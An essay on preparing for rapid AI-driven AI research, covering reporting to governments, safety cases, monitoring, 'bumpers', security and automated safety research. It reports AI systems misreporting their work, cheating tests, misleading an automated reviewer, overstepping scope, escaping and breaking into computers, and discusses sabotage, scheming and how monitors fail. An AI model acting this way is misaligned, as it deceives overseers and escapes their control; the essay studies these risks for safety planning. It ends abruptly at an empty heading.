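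- **Whether one has started.** Companies would report the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of progress, such as how quickly their algorithms become more efficient.
- **Whether people are still in control.** Companies would report how they decide to use a new model more widely inside the company, which high-stakes research decisions involve AI, who oversees it, and what has gone wrong.

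The second kind would have been the most useful in 2026, because it is what METR spent eleven weeks trying to establish. The third would cover problems that California's definition of an incident leaves out.

Chan and colleagues also proposed that outside evaluators test models before a company uses them internally, not only before release. They suggested placing auditors or supervisors permanently inside some companies, and compared this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at nuclear plants and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's supervision of national banks. In both cases, industry fees help pay for supervision, but the inspectors work for the government and companies can't choose them. Similar supervision of AI companies would avoid the main weakness of both the Illinois auditors and METR's arrangement.

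Resident supervisors could also save a lot of time. Suppose research starts to speed up on 1 January and the company needs until the end of February to be sure. It tells officials in its next quarterly summary at the end of March, and they spend April asking questions. By then, a third of a twelve-month crunch time has passed. If the officials then send in investigators who take eleven weeks, as METR did, they get an answer in mid-July, with less than half of the period left. Resident supervisors could start measuring in January. A quarterly report with the right figures would help less than resident supervisors, but far more than a report without those figures.

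Early warning is useful only if governments can act on it. Chan and colleagues wanted governments to consider limits on how much capabilities could rise in a given period, safety conditions for continuing development, and ways to pause particular research workloads with the help of the data centres that run them. They call the first a "speed limit" in the summary of GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They argued that governments must prepare such measures in advance because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

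They acknowledged that a badly written power could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. They also did not specify the trigger, saying that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely enough to detect and that this needs more work. So a government with all the data they asked for would still have to decide how much acceleration was too much.

### Telling the public or telling officials

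Cotra thought publishing the information would probably be a lot better than giving it only to a government agency. Nobody yet knows exactly which indicators matter, and researchers will keep changing their minds as they learn more. Government agencies often lack technical staff. An agency with ten or even fifty people would struggle to interpret the evidence quickly, be confident enough to raise the alarm, and get anyone to listen. METR's experience supports her on the first point. Its specialists could give only a wide range even after weeks inside Anthropic, and an official with only a short written summary would do worse.

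Cotra makes a stronger argument still, that public data would make an alarm easier to believe. She compared an alarm about an intelligence explosion to the alarm about COVID, or to the weeks of public argument after Joe Biden's poor debate performance in 2024, which ended with him leaving the presidential race. A small group of officials would have found it very hard to bring about his withdrawal alone. With public data, technical experts who had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion could check for themselves. Cotra thought it would be very powerful if a known sceptic such as Narayanan examined the figures and said one was happening.

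Commercial secrecy may not stop governments from getting the information they need. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had worked at Australia's Productivity Commission, a government agency that could demand almost any document from any company, though it rarely used the power. Companies might hand over more if specialists kept it confidential. Requiring them to publish everything could give them a reason to measure less, since they would have to disclose whatever they found. Governments can also choose how many staff to give an agency. The UK's AI Security Institute has enough technical expertise to run its own tests of frontier models, and New York has already made developers pay for their regulator.

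The security argument is more serious. Publishing details of how to automate research would help every competitor, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's report, and some of those competitors could be hostile states. Even disclosing that research had sped up could provoke conflict. Chan and colleagues warned that if a state seemed about to turn a modest lead into a decisive one, its rivals might threaten or take pre-emptive action. However, the same paper recommends that countries share information about incidents and agree on norms for reporting early warnings, which would be hard if each kept its own indicators secret.

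Confidential reporting also creates a security risk, because it would make it easier for officials to abuse what they learn. If officials alone knew that a company was pulling far ahead, they could use that knowledge to gain privileged access to its models, or to halt a rival's work on grounds that outsiders couldn't check. Chan and colleagues worried about this kind of abuse.

Much of the disagreement goes away if companies publish how fast they are moving and tell only officials how they are doing it. A figure such as "1.9 times the old pace" is commercially sensitive, but competitors can't learn the methods from it. Cotra accepted that telling governments was better than telling no one, and she didn't think it was worth fighting for every item on her list at once.

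But publishing a bare number wouldn't convince sceptics such as Naam. Governments could instead let more outside experts, including sceptics, see the confidential evidence. If Narayanan saw it and changed his mind, he could say so publicly without revealing any of it.

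## What can be prepared beforehand, and would it still work?

Even if a government learned in time that AI research was speeding up, it would have to rely mostly on safety measures that companies had already built. Many of these take months or years to put in place, so people can usefully work on them before crunch time. It is harder to know whether methods that work on today's models will work on far more capable ones.

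### What Bowman wanted done first

Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) lists nineteen goals for the years before transformative AI. Staying close to the frontier, subject to strict safety rules, is near the top, because a company without the best models can't do much to make them safe. That goal is also the most likely to bring crunch time forward, since every company that keeps up puts pressure on the others.

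He thought developers at this stage would need to get a lot of useful work out of systems at or somewhat beyond the level of human experts without anything going badly wrong, but wouldn't need to fully solve alignment. A company might get by with an assistant used only in-house, under heavy supervision, but he thought this would leave the company in "a very delicate situation". The main research he had in mind was scalable oversight, which means finding ways to supervise work that people struggle to check unaided.

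In case alignment failed, Bowman wanted safeguards outside the model that would prevent serious harm even if the model was trying to cause it. Researchers would test these safeguards by building small, deliberately misaligned models and having them try to get past them. He thought this work might matter as much as alignment at first, partly because progress on it looked easier to measure.

He also wanted the company to keep a few draft safety cases for situations it might face, and to choose research that would fill gaps in them. He hoped some of the best evidence would come from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. If researchers could read a model's aims directly, they wouldn't have to infer them from its behaviour. Evaluations had to be ready one stage ahead, because a good test takes many attempts to get right.

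Bowman proposed a test of the company's rules and named it after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher well known for his scepticism about these dangers. The rules pass if another developer could adopt them, put someone in charge who thought most of the worries were nonsense, and still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everybody could see.

### How far the work had got by late 2026

Alignment was good enough for products, but OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depended heavily on security and sandboxes during research. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved in September, not only overstepped its scope but was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what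 it had and hadn't done.

Safeguards against a hostile model had improved more, after the July break-ins exposed many gaps. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system OpenAI had in August. Classifiers checked a model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produced and passed anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If they couldn't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered, which a company could probably afford throughout crunch time.

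An hour may be too long, though, since 15 real computers ran Mythos 5's malicious software in about that time. OpenAI has since shortened the last step. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November, research jobs now stop producing output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The switch is built into the system that runs the models, so research teams don't need to build their own. Most of the delay now comes from noticing a problem and deciding what to do.

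OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The test is sensible, but a misaligned model that found a way out would have a reason not to report it.

Safety cases for AI went from sketches to routine use in about two years. In 2024 Anthropic published drafts for an imaginary model that, as far as its developers could tell, might be able to cause a catastrophe or undermine their monitoring. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that engineers in safety-critical industries had long used such documents. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because making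 them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, though OpenAI was using them by November.

According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's September post, a different team member looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Any one of the reviewers, who include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, can stop the training run. The run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a priority alert. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice.

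The veto doesn't do well on Bowman's LeCun test, since a reviewer who thought the risks were nonsense would never use it. The automatic pause does better, though an impatient employee could still dismiss the alerts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By November OpenAI was also requiring a safety review before a model was used internally or released to the public.

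Interpretability had become a working tool, but it hadn't delivered the kind of proof Bowman hoped for. OpenAI's classifiers use a model's internal activity in a simple way, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, would study OpenAI's training runs from inside. Barak had predicted in January 2025 that explanations of a model's inner workings would be either readable or reliable, but not both, because the workings are messy. He still thought they could help researchers compare two training methods, for example to see which led to more deception. Greenblatt was more sceptical in 2024, putting the chance that interpretability would cut the risk tenfold at under 10%.

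Evaluations fell furthest behind. When Opus 5 outgrew Anthropic's automated research tasks, the company had no next stage of tests ready and had to rely on its staff's impressions.

Bowman also wanted respected outside organisations to judge safety cases, and he called their absence the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't fix itself. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Goodfire and Apollo Research. Apollo was to have six people inside the company for four months, checking, for example, the claim that models had not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. The assessors can publish their conclusions, but Bowman suggested that companies commit to deferring to outsiders on the decision itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. It would have trouble meeting his condition that the judges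 have no conflict of interest, because it would be judging its own founders.

### Bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers*, Bowman's 2025 proposal from Anthropic, assumes that nobody will understand alignment properly in time. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers would train a model as well as they know how and audit it repeatedly with many different methods. If an audit turned up a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training, change something and try again. Monitoring after release would give them further chances to catch a problem.

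Bowman bets that this process will usually end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that gets through will very probably be aligned. He thinks about half a dozen methods would be enough, though none would be reliable alone. If six methods each caught 70% of misaligned models, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss only about one in 1,400. If they all missed the same models, they would miss three in ten. A model that can recognise tests might get past several methods at once, so the variety of the bumpers matters at least as much as their number.

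Training models repeatedly until one passes also creates a problem that Bowman calls selection pressure. The table uses invented figures to show a simple version of it. It assumes that each training attempt has the same chance of producing a misaligned model, that an aligned model always passes, and that a misaligned one sometimes does.

| Chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model | Average attempts before one passes, if 1% slip through | Chance that the passing model is misaligned, if 1% slip through | The same, if 10% slip through |
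|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% | 9% |
| 90% | 9 | 8% | 47% |
| 99% | 50 | 50% | 91% |

Even very good bumpers can't make up for a training method that almost always fails. Someone who thinks ordinary training usually works will trust a model that passes, while a pessimist like Yudkowsky could accept the same test results and still expect disaster. The number of attempts it takes to get a passing model helps show who is right, because a company that needed 50 should doubt both its bumpers and its training method. Real bumpers would also get worse with use, which the table doesn't account for. Bowman thought an excellent set might last thousands of rounds, but that a set of only two or three might fail after a handful.

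OpenAI and Anthropic have already put one of the bumpers at risk by accident. During some reinforcement learning at both companies, automated graders could see the models' written reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. This could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's analysis found no sign that this had happened, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, graders shouldn't see the reasoning.

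In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz accepted that developers can learn from failures if they use them to find the underlying problem. But if they only patch each new symptom, he wrote, they are "sitting on a time bomb". Bowman's plan requires developers to look for the cause, but he expected the plan to become unreliable once systems were much better than people at reasoning, especially about AI safety, because the systems might find ways past the bumpers that no human tester had imagined.

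### Security against theft

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere. For the first transformative systems, Bowman wanted security that would stop everyone except the most sophisticated state attackers. He left defence against a state's top-priority attacks to the second chapter of his plan, and expected it to require drastic steps such as disconnecting computers from outside networks and denying most researchers access to some systems. Research findings may be even harder to protect than weights, because some fit into a few sentences that employees will remember when they leave.

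Commenting on *The Checklist*, Greenblatt thought the strongest security had to come sooner. He considered this the most important thing to work on now if transformative AI arrives soon. He wanted companies to reach the fifth security level defined by RAND, a research institute, by the time AI had made work on AI software five times as productive, and to exceed that level within about a year. He accepted that this would slow companies down a lot, especially if they rushed.

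That is a good argument for starting early, and some of the time to prepare has already passed. METR's November estimate implies a 2.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity at Anthropic, about halfway to Greenblatt's mark.

Security at OpenAI was far from that level in 2026. Its own agents took control of a group of its research computers in July, so a determined state could probably have done at least as much. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Independent researchers also found several flaws, which OpenAI at first dismissed.

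The repairs were slow even though OpenAI treated them as urgent. It said in August that a significant number of research jobs were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. A company that put off this work until AI was doing most of its research would have to choose between stopping research at the worst moment and continuing without protection. Some of the repairs should also help against thieves, since limiting what each account can reach hinders human intruders as well as models, but they do less to stop an employee from selling what he knows.

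### Money, masks and decisions

Philanthropists and governments could keep money in reserve to buy a lot of AI labour for safety work once it becomes good enough. But AI labour might become much more expensive just when they need it. At 80,000 Hours' rough price of $2 an hour for a chip, $100 million would rent about 5,700 chips for a year. If each chip could do the work of a human professional and companies bid the price up to $20 an hour, the same money would rent about 570. A funder who contracted for computing power in advance would avoid the rise if the supplier honoured the contract.

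Barak would rather have companies use a fixed, sufficiently high share of their computing power for safety all along than plan to devote it to safety first and products later. A reserve works only if someone recognises the right moment to use it, and he doubts there will be a clear one. But philanthropists don't control the companies' chips, so they may have no better option than a reserve.

Protective equipment has an even longer lead time. Cotra listed it among the things to do early because factories take years to build, however clever the AI systems are. AI might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it on volunteers, wait to see how their bodies respond, and manufacture the doses. Good masks can work against a germ that nobody has identified yet, so people can stockpile them without predicting the threat.

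A simple computer security fix can take many years to spread. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method of checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew about its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. If AI systems found thousands of new software flaws during crunch time, a power company would benefit only if it already had a way to install the fixes quickly. Bowman therefore wanted developers to help governments strengthen critical infrastructure in advance.

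Companies also need staff who can make decisions quickly, and they need to be able to survive the consequences. Bowman wanted Anthropic to prepare financially and practically for a pause that might have no clear end, so that the company could recover from it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since had shorter pauses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, which Anthropic said was unrelated to any safety incident. Neither company has had to find out whether it could keep its staff and customers through a year-long pause.

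### What to do early and what to leave

Work should come early if it takes a long time no matter how much AI labour is available, or if a failure can't be undone. It can wait if later systems would do it much better, or if nobody can study its subject yet.

| Work | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | Early | Nobody can take back stolen weights |
| Protective equipment and vaccine capacity | Early | Factories and human trials set the pace |
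| Monitoring, secure records and off switches | Early | Later discoveries are useless without systems to apply them |
| Tests and data on how models misbehave | Early | Good tests take many attempts, and nobody can collect old data later |
| Making the first AI researchers trustworthy | Early | Everything they produce depends on it |
| Contracts for computing power | Early | The price may rise when AI labour becomes valuable |
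| Aligning AI far beyond human ability | Mostly later | Researchers will have closer examples to study and more AI help |
| Detailed safety rules for such AI | Later | Rules that guess wrong commit companies to pointless work |
| Tools that help leaders make difficult decisions | Mostly later | Better models will make better tools, and leaders will need them most then |

If Barak is right, the later items are riskier than they look. He expected that by the time an AI was expert at safety research, people would already be using powerful AI agents widely, including in many places where AI could do great harm. Any work left until then would have to compete for staff, chips and attention with problems already happening.

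### Would the methods work on stronger systems?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain why MIRI thinks developers must succeed on the first critical try. A developer trains a model on tasks that people can grade, in situations where it can't cause a disaster. A much more capable successor might have options that never came up in training, such as overthrowing governments or replacing people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. Training wouldn't have shown how it would respond to such options, and Yudkowsky and Soares think most of the aims it might turn out to have would be incompatible with human survival.

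The safety researcher Joshua Clymer replied in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. He thinks an AI takeover is plausible, but he doesn't think the argument justifies near certainty, because developers don't have to make the jump all at once. They could start with AI agents whose work people can still check, and which reliably follow instructions on research projects that would take an expert about 12 months. These agents would then build a system that developers could trust with 24-month projects, and so on. Each generation would only have to align a slightly more capable one.

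To let weaker systems judge a stronger one, Clymer suggested having many 12-month agents grade a single 24-month agent. The graders could also set hard forecasting questions about past events, whose answers they have and the stronger system doesn't. As AI systems did more work that people couldn't evaluate, they would also put more effort into evaluating that work.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated something like this in their book. They argue that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI until the problem was solved. Clymer thinks the first agents need to be trustworthy only on year-long research tasks similar to those they trained on. He accepts that they might already be scheming by then, but sees no reason to be sure of it.

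One commenter thought Clymer was assuming the answer. Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where a program can at least check whether it changed the tests. It is much harder to check whether a proposed change will make the next AI more obedient or only better at escaping oversight. In a well-known early experiment, a simulated robot hand fooled human graders by learning to look as if it was holding a ball. Clymer answered that a slightly weaker AI would eventually do the overseeing, so people only have to get the first system right. That makes the problem smaller, but the first system still has to do the kind of work that is hardest to grade.

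A chain of small steps can also fail gradually. If each generation had a 99% chance of being as well aligned as the one before, all ten steps in a chain of ten would succeed about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 60%, and at 90% to about 35%. Clymer hopes that errors will shrink, because a system that follows instructions well will build one that follows them better. Yudkowsky and Soares' case is strongest if errors grow, or if a system learns to hide them.

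GPT-6.1 Astra's greater deceptiveness is a small example of a step backwards. OpenAI's staff noticed it before release, so people could still catch the error at this level of ability. But people had built both models, so we can learn little from this case about what happens when AI systems choose the changes.

### Evidence on whether training generalises

Experiments suggest that training often affects behaviour far beyond the examples used, so the effects of a training mistake can spread as well as good behaviour. Clymer cited research in which models trained to follow instructions on a narrow task, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions in other languages and in programming. Bowman's bumpers proposal cited harmful results, including emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, made it behave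 badly on unrelated tasks too.

The most useful evidence from 2026 comes from the long-running OpenAI model that failed during internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. The company found that when the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in real use.

This supports both sides to some extent. Making a model more persistent was enough to expose gaps in the old tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the same on a larger scale. Bowman said in 2025 that researchers had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. The new tests suggest that this was still true, but OpenAI learned what to test for only by letting staff use the model. That is a reasonable way to learn while failures are small, but it would be a terrible way to learn about a system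 that could take over.

Each step seems to be getting harder to understand. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the company's large training runs are fundamentally experiments, that the results sometimes surprise the company, and that they become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. InfoCom reported that OpenAI has also found models harder to monitor as their abilities grow. These remarks suggest that the best evidence about a new model may get weaker as the need for it increases, though they aren't measurements.

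Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present models, so he thinks lessons from present models carry over, and that a safety method that shows no sign of working now probably won't work later. He also disputes that everything depends on one system. In his view, the damage a misaligned AI can do depends on its power compared with others, so aligned systems could keep it in check as long as they had more computing power behind them. This is less reassuring if companies train all their systems in similar ways, because the systems might then fail together, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

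At the end of November, OpenAI proposed a rule that would test some of this in stages. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A company would then find out that a method was failing before it built the next system. The rule couldn't test the methods under the conditions in which an AI first became able to take over, but it would show how well they had worked at earlier stages.

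## Could AI systems do the safety work, and would companies let them?

By late 2026, AI systems could do some safety research well, mainly when a score showed whether a method had worked. They were much worse at research that takes judgement, which includes some of the most important safety work. Even if they improved, companies might use most of them to make the next model more capable.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan, more or less, to have AI help make later AI safe. In her version, the first systems that can automate a lot of research would do the work of controlling and aligning the next generation, which would do the same for the generation after it. They would also help with other defences, such as fixing software flaws before criminals find them. She granted that expecting the cause of a problem to solve it sounds crazy, but pointed out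 that the police also got cars when cars made drive-by shootings possible.

The plan needs the three conditions Cotra set for making use of crunch time: AI that becomes useful for safety before it becomes uncontrollable, enough warning, and enough time. It also needs AI systems that are good at more than AI research, and a way for people to rely on the systems' work before they're sure the systems are aligned.

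### How the plan could fail in principle

**The helper is misaligned.** A misaligned AI might do poor safety work on purpose while working well on everything else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith called this "differential sabotage" in his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. Wiblin suggested to Cotra that it was mainly a problem for alignment research, where people would be asking the AI to align itself. She disagreed, arguing that an AI that wanted to be able to threaten people with a bioweapon would have a reason to do bad work on biodefence. It would also have a reason not to help people think more clearly, because they might work out that it was misaligned.

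She was "reasonably bullish" about closely supervising early systems that people don't fully trust to get useful work out of them. But if people check everything, the work goes only as fast as they can check it, and if they check too little, they give the AI the power to take over. If the AI systems helped only with making AI more capable, she hoped the public would find out and that this would lead to a slowdown. People would then have to do the safety work themselves.

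In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) argue that having AI do safety research could fail even if the AI isn't scheming, because people can't reliably check some of the work. Some research tasks have a clear standard of success, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Others depend on judgement, and on some of those people keep making the same mistakes. Many 19th-century physicists, for example, believed without good evidence that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Later experiments and Einstein's theory corrected that mistake, and it did no great harm, but a company that wrongly concluded its next model was safe might not get a chance to correct itself.

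Two of these judgements matter most for safety. Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious damage just to see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and decide how much the results prove. They also have to combine all the evidence. Twenty studies might find that a model is safe, but if they all assume that it couldn't tell when it was being tested, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

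Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make both problems worse. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they can produce more research than people can read. Training on human approval also leaves behind the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. Some of those mistakes would be odd, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model taking it. Current models already cheat or bluff when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but this will get more difficult as the work gets harder.

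This is worse than failing to find a way to align the next model, because developers who knew they had failed could stop, but here they would believe they had succeeded and go ahead.

AI systems might be very good at AI research and bad at the other work that safety requires. Cotra expects them to do best at tasks where success can be judged quickly. A company can train a model to write convincing proposals by having people approve or reject each one, but training one to manage thousands of people and robots for a year is much harder. Her partial remedy is to have these systems work on giving the next models the skills they lack, such as biodefence or moral philosophy. This would use up some of crunch time, and it wouldn't work if the first systems were too narrow to do it.

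### When could people hand over the job?

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. One is the capability loop behind an intelligence explosion. In the other, the safety loop, people use sufficiently safe AI to get better at making AI safe, measuring its dangers, and holding back development when necessary. The plan succeeds if the safety loop stays ahead of the capability loop or restrains it. AI could therefore help even if it were mediocre at alignment research, for example by forecasting risks or finding terms that rival countries would accept.

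He thinks the most valuable time for this is a "sweet spot", in which AI can radically improve safety work but couldn't take over even if it tried, given the precautions in place. Better security and monitoring would widen it. But he isn't sure it exists, because AI might become able to take over before it was much help. Even if it does exist, it might pass too quickly to use. After the sweet spot, people would be relying on the AI to choose not to take over.

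One reader objected that different developers have different safe limits, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he knew this and had simplified on purpose. The simplification is still a serious limitation, because one careful company could stay in its sweet spot while a careless one moved past its own.

Eventually people might let AI systems run the safety work without checking it, which researchers call deference. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggested that these systems must not be scheming, must do their honest best on long, messy, confusing work that nobody can check, and must have judgement that rivals that of the top human safety experts. They would also have to stay that way through the equivalent of decades of human work. He called this a reasonable target, but said that nobody really knows what level would be enough.

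The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect, because they could improve their own alignment and judgement and pass the gains on to their successors. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this is possible, though getting it started may be very hard. He would hand the work over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, since weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. These systems might already work more than 30 times as fast as people, so smarter ones would add little useful speed.

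If the handover started well, he guessed the AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with perhaps one month's lead over outside threats. That figure assumes the hard part has already gone well. His post mostly sets scheming aside, although he thinks avoiding it is a large part of the difficulty. He also says a rushed handover would be hugely risky and he would much rather buy time.

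### What AI researchers managed in 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI on safety work that is easy to score. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time, in small open models. These included deception, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy, meaning giving in to whatever the user believes. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could see one another's results but couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

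The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed, combined across three to five tests by a geometric mean. This kind of average is low for methods that do well on some tests and badly on others. A method that closed 40% of the gap on three tests and none on a fourth would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 30%. The researchers also excluded any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

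For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on an extra test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents only reduced the problems and did not eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy, the full team closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to come up with a method, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the study's figure of $4 an hour per agent, a team of five would cost about $130 in model use over that time, while eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200.

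Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. More interestingly, giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their performance. For this kind of work, people seem to have been most useful in choosing the problem and the tests.

Another experiment in the study was closer to Cotra's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model by Epoch's index. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it brought the model to 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. But the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Nobody tested whether the improvement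 would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning.

Some agents cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, most of them unchanged methods that an agent resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer, for example by disguising a plan that broke the rules. No cheating method became a reported result, but a scheming AI would try harder to avoid detection than these agents did.

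In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

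The agents proposed research directions much like the human authors' own. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the papers weren't good enough and spotted many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

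Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, is a well-known sceptic about rapid AI progress. But bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the agents broke explicit length limits and failed every round of their own AI reviews. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

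The same model succeeded at one task and failed at the other mainly because the second left it more to decide. Anthropic's agents got a score after every attempt, so they could see whether they were getting closer. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide what would count as an answer, what evidence would settle it, and when to give up and start again. They got written criticism, but still had to work out what to try next. Greenblatt's standard requires skill at making these decisions, so the agents of mid-2026 were a long way below it.

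Safety research needs both kinds of work. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no test to improve on when a failure is new or rare. Some failures may also appear only when an AI works for days at a time. Agents can make at most 96 attempts in 48 hours if each training run takes half an hour, but only one if the failure takes two days to appear. Alignment work could then fall behind capability work even if the AI was equally good at both.

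### Would companies put AI to work on safety?

Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies never move much of their AI labour to safety. In October 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that companies made no real quantitative claims about how much they would move, and that they would be under tremendous pressure from competitors at the crucial time. She imagined that a company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very smart people might assign only 100 of them to safety. That might be more than its human safety staff, but it is 0.1% of the total. If safety needed one unit of work for every ten units of capability work, the company would have to assign about 9,100.

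The best-known figure predates the interview. In 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The company disbanded the team in May 2024. The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of what it has today will be about 0.7% of what it has in three years. A useful commitment would have to be a share of whatever the company has when crunch time arrives.

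The main promises of autumn 2026, on embedded evaluators and in the White House accord, were about oversight. A company could keep all of them and still give safety research 0.1% of its AI labour.

A law fixing the share of computing power that companies use for safety would be hard to write, because someone would have to decide what counts as safety research. A generous definition might include all the computing power OpenAI uses for monitoring, for example, though that is used to watch today's models rather than to work out how to align the next ones. Cotra thought enforcement would need regulators with deep technical knowledge, which governments don't have. Wiblin suggested companies could agree to use half of their computing power for safety, so that none fell behind the others. Cotra expected such an agreement to conflict with competition law, though governments could make an exception.

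She would rather see the share rise on a schedule as AI gets better, because large companies are bad at sudden changes. She also wants honest reports on how much human labour, AI labour and model training goes to safety. These reports would at least show outsiders whether a company was on course before it had to make the biggest shift.

Companies have some commercial reasons to do part of this work. Customers also want AI that tries hard on tasks they can't easily check, and Greenblatt expects this demand to lead companies to solve some of the problems that block deference. Carlsmith makes a similar point in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* about evaluation, which companies need to automate almost any difficult job. But he warns that those solutions might arrive too late in an intelligence explosion to help.

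Philanthropists could pay for safety work that companies neglect. When Cotra was at Open Philanthropy, more than 80% of its grant money went on people's salaries, and she thought that within a few years most of it might go on AI labour. She suggested investing in chip makers, so that the fund would grow if computing power became more expensive, or buying chips and renting them out until crunch time. A foundation might still move too slowly. Open Philanthropy's grants often went through two to four layers of approval, and Wiblin could imagine donors hesitating for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm.

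### The missing step

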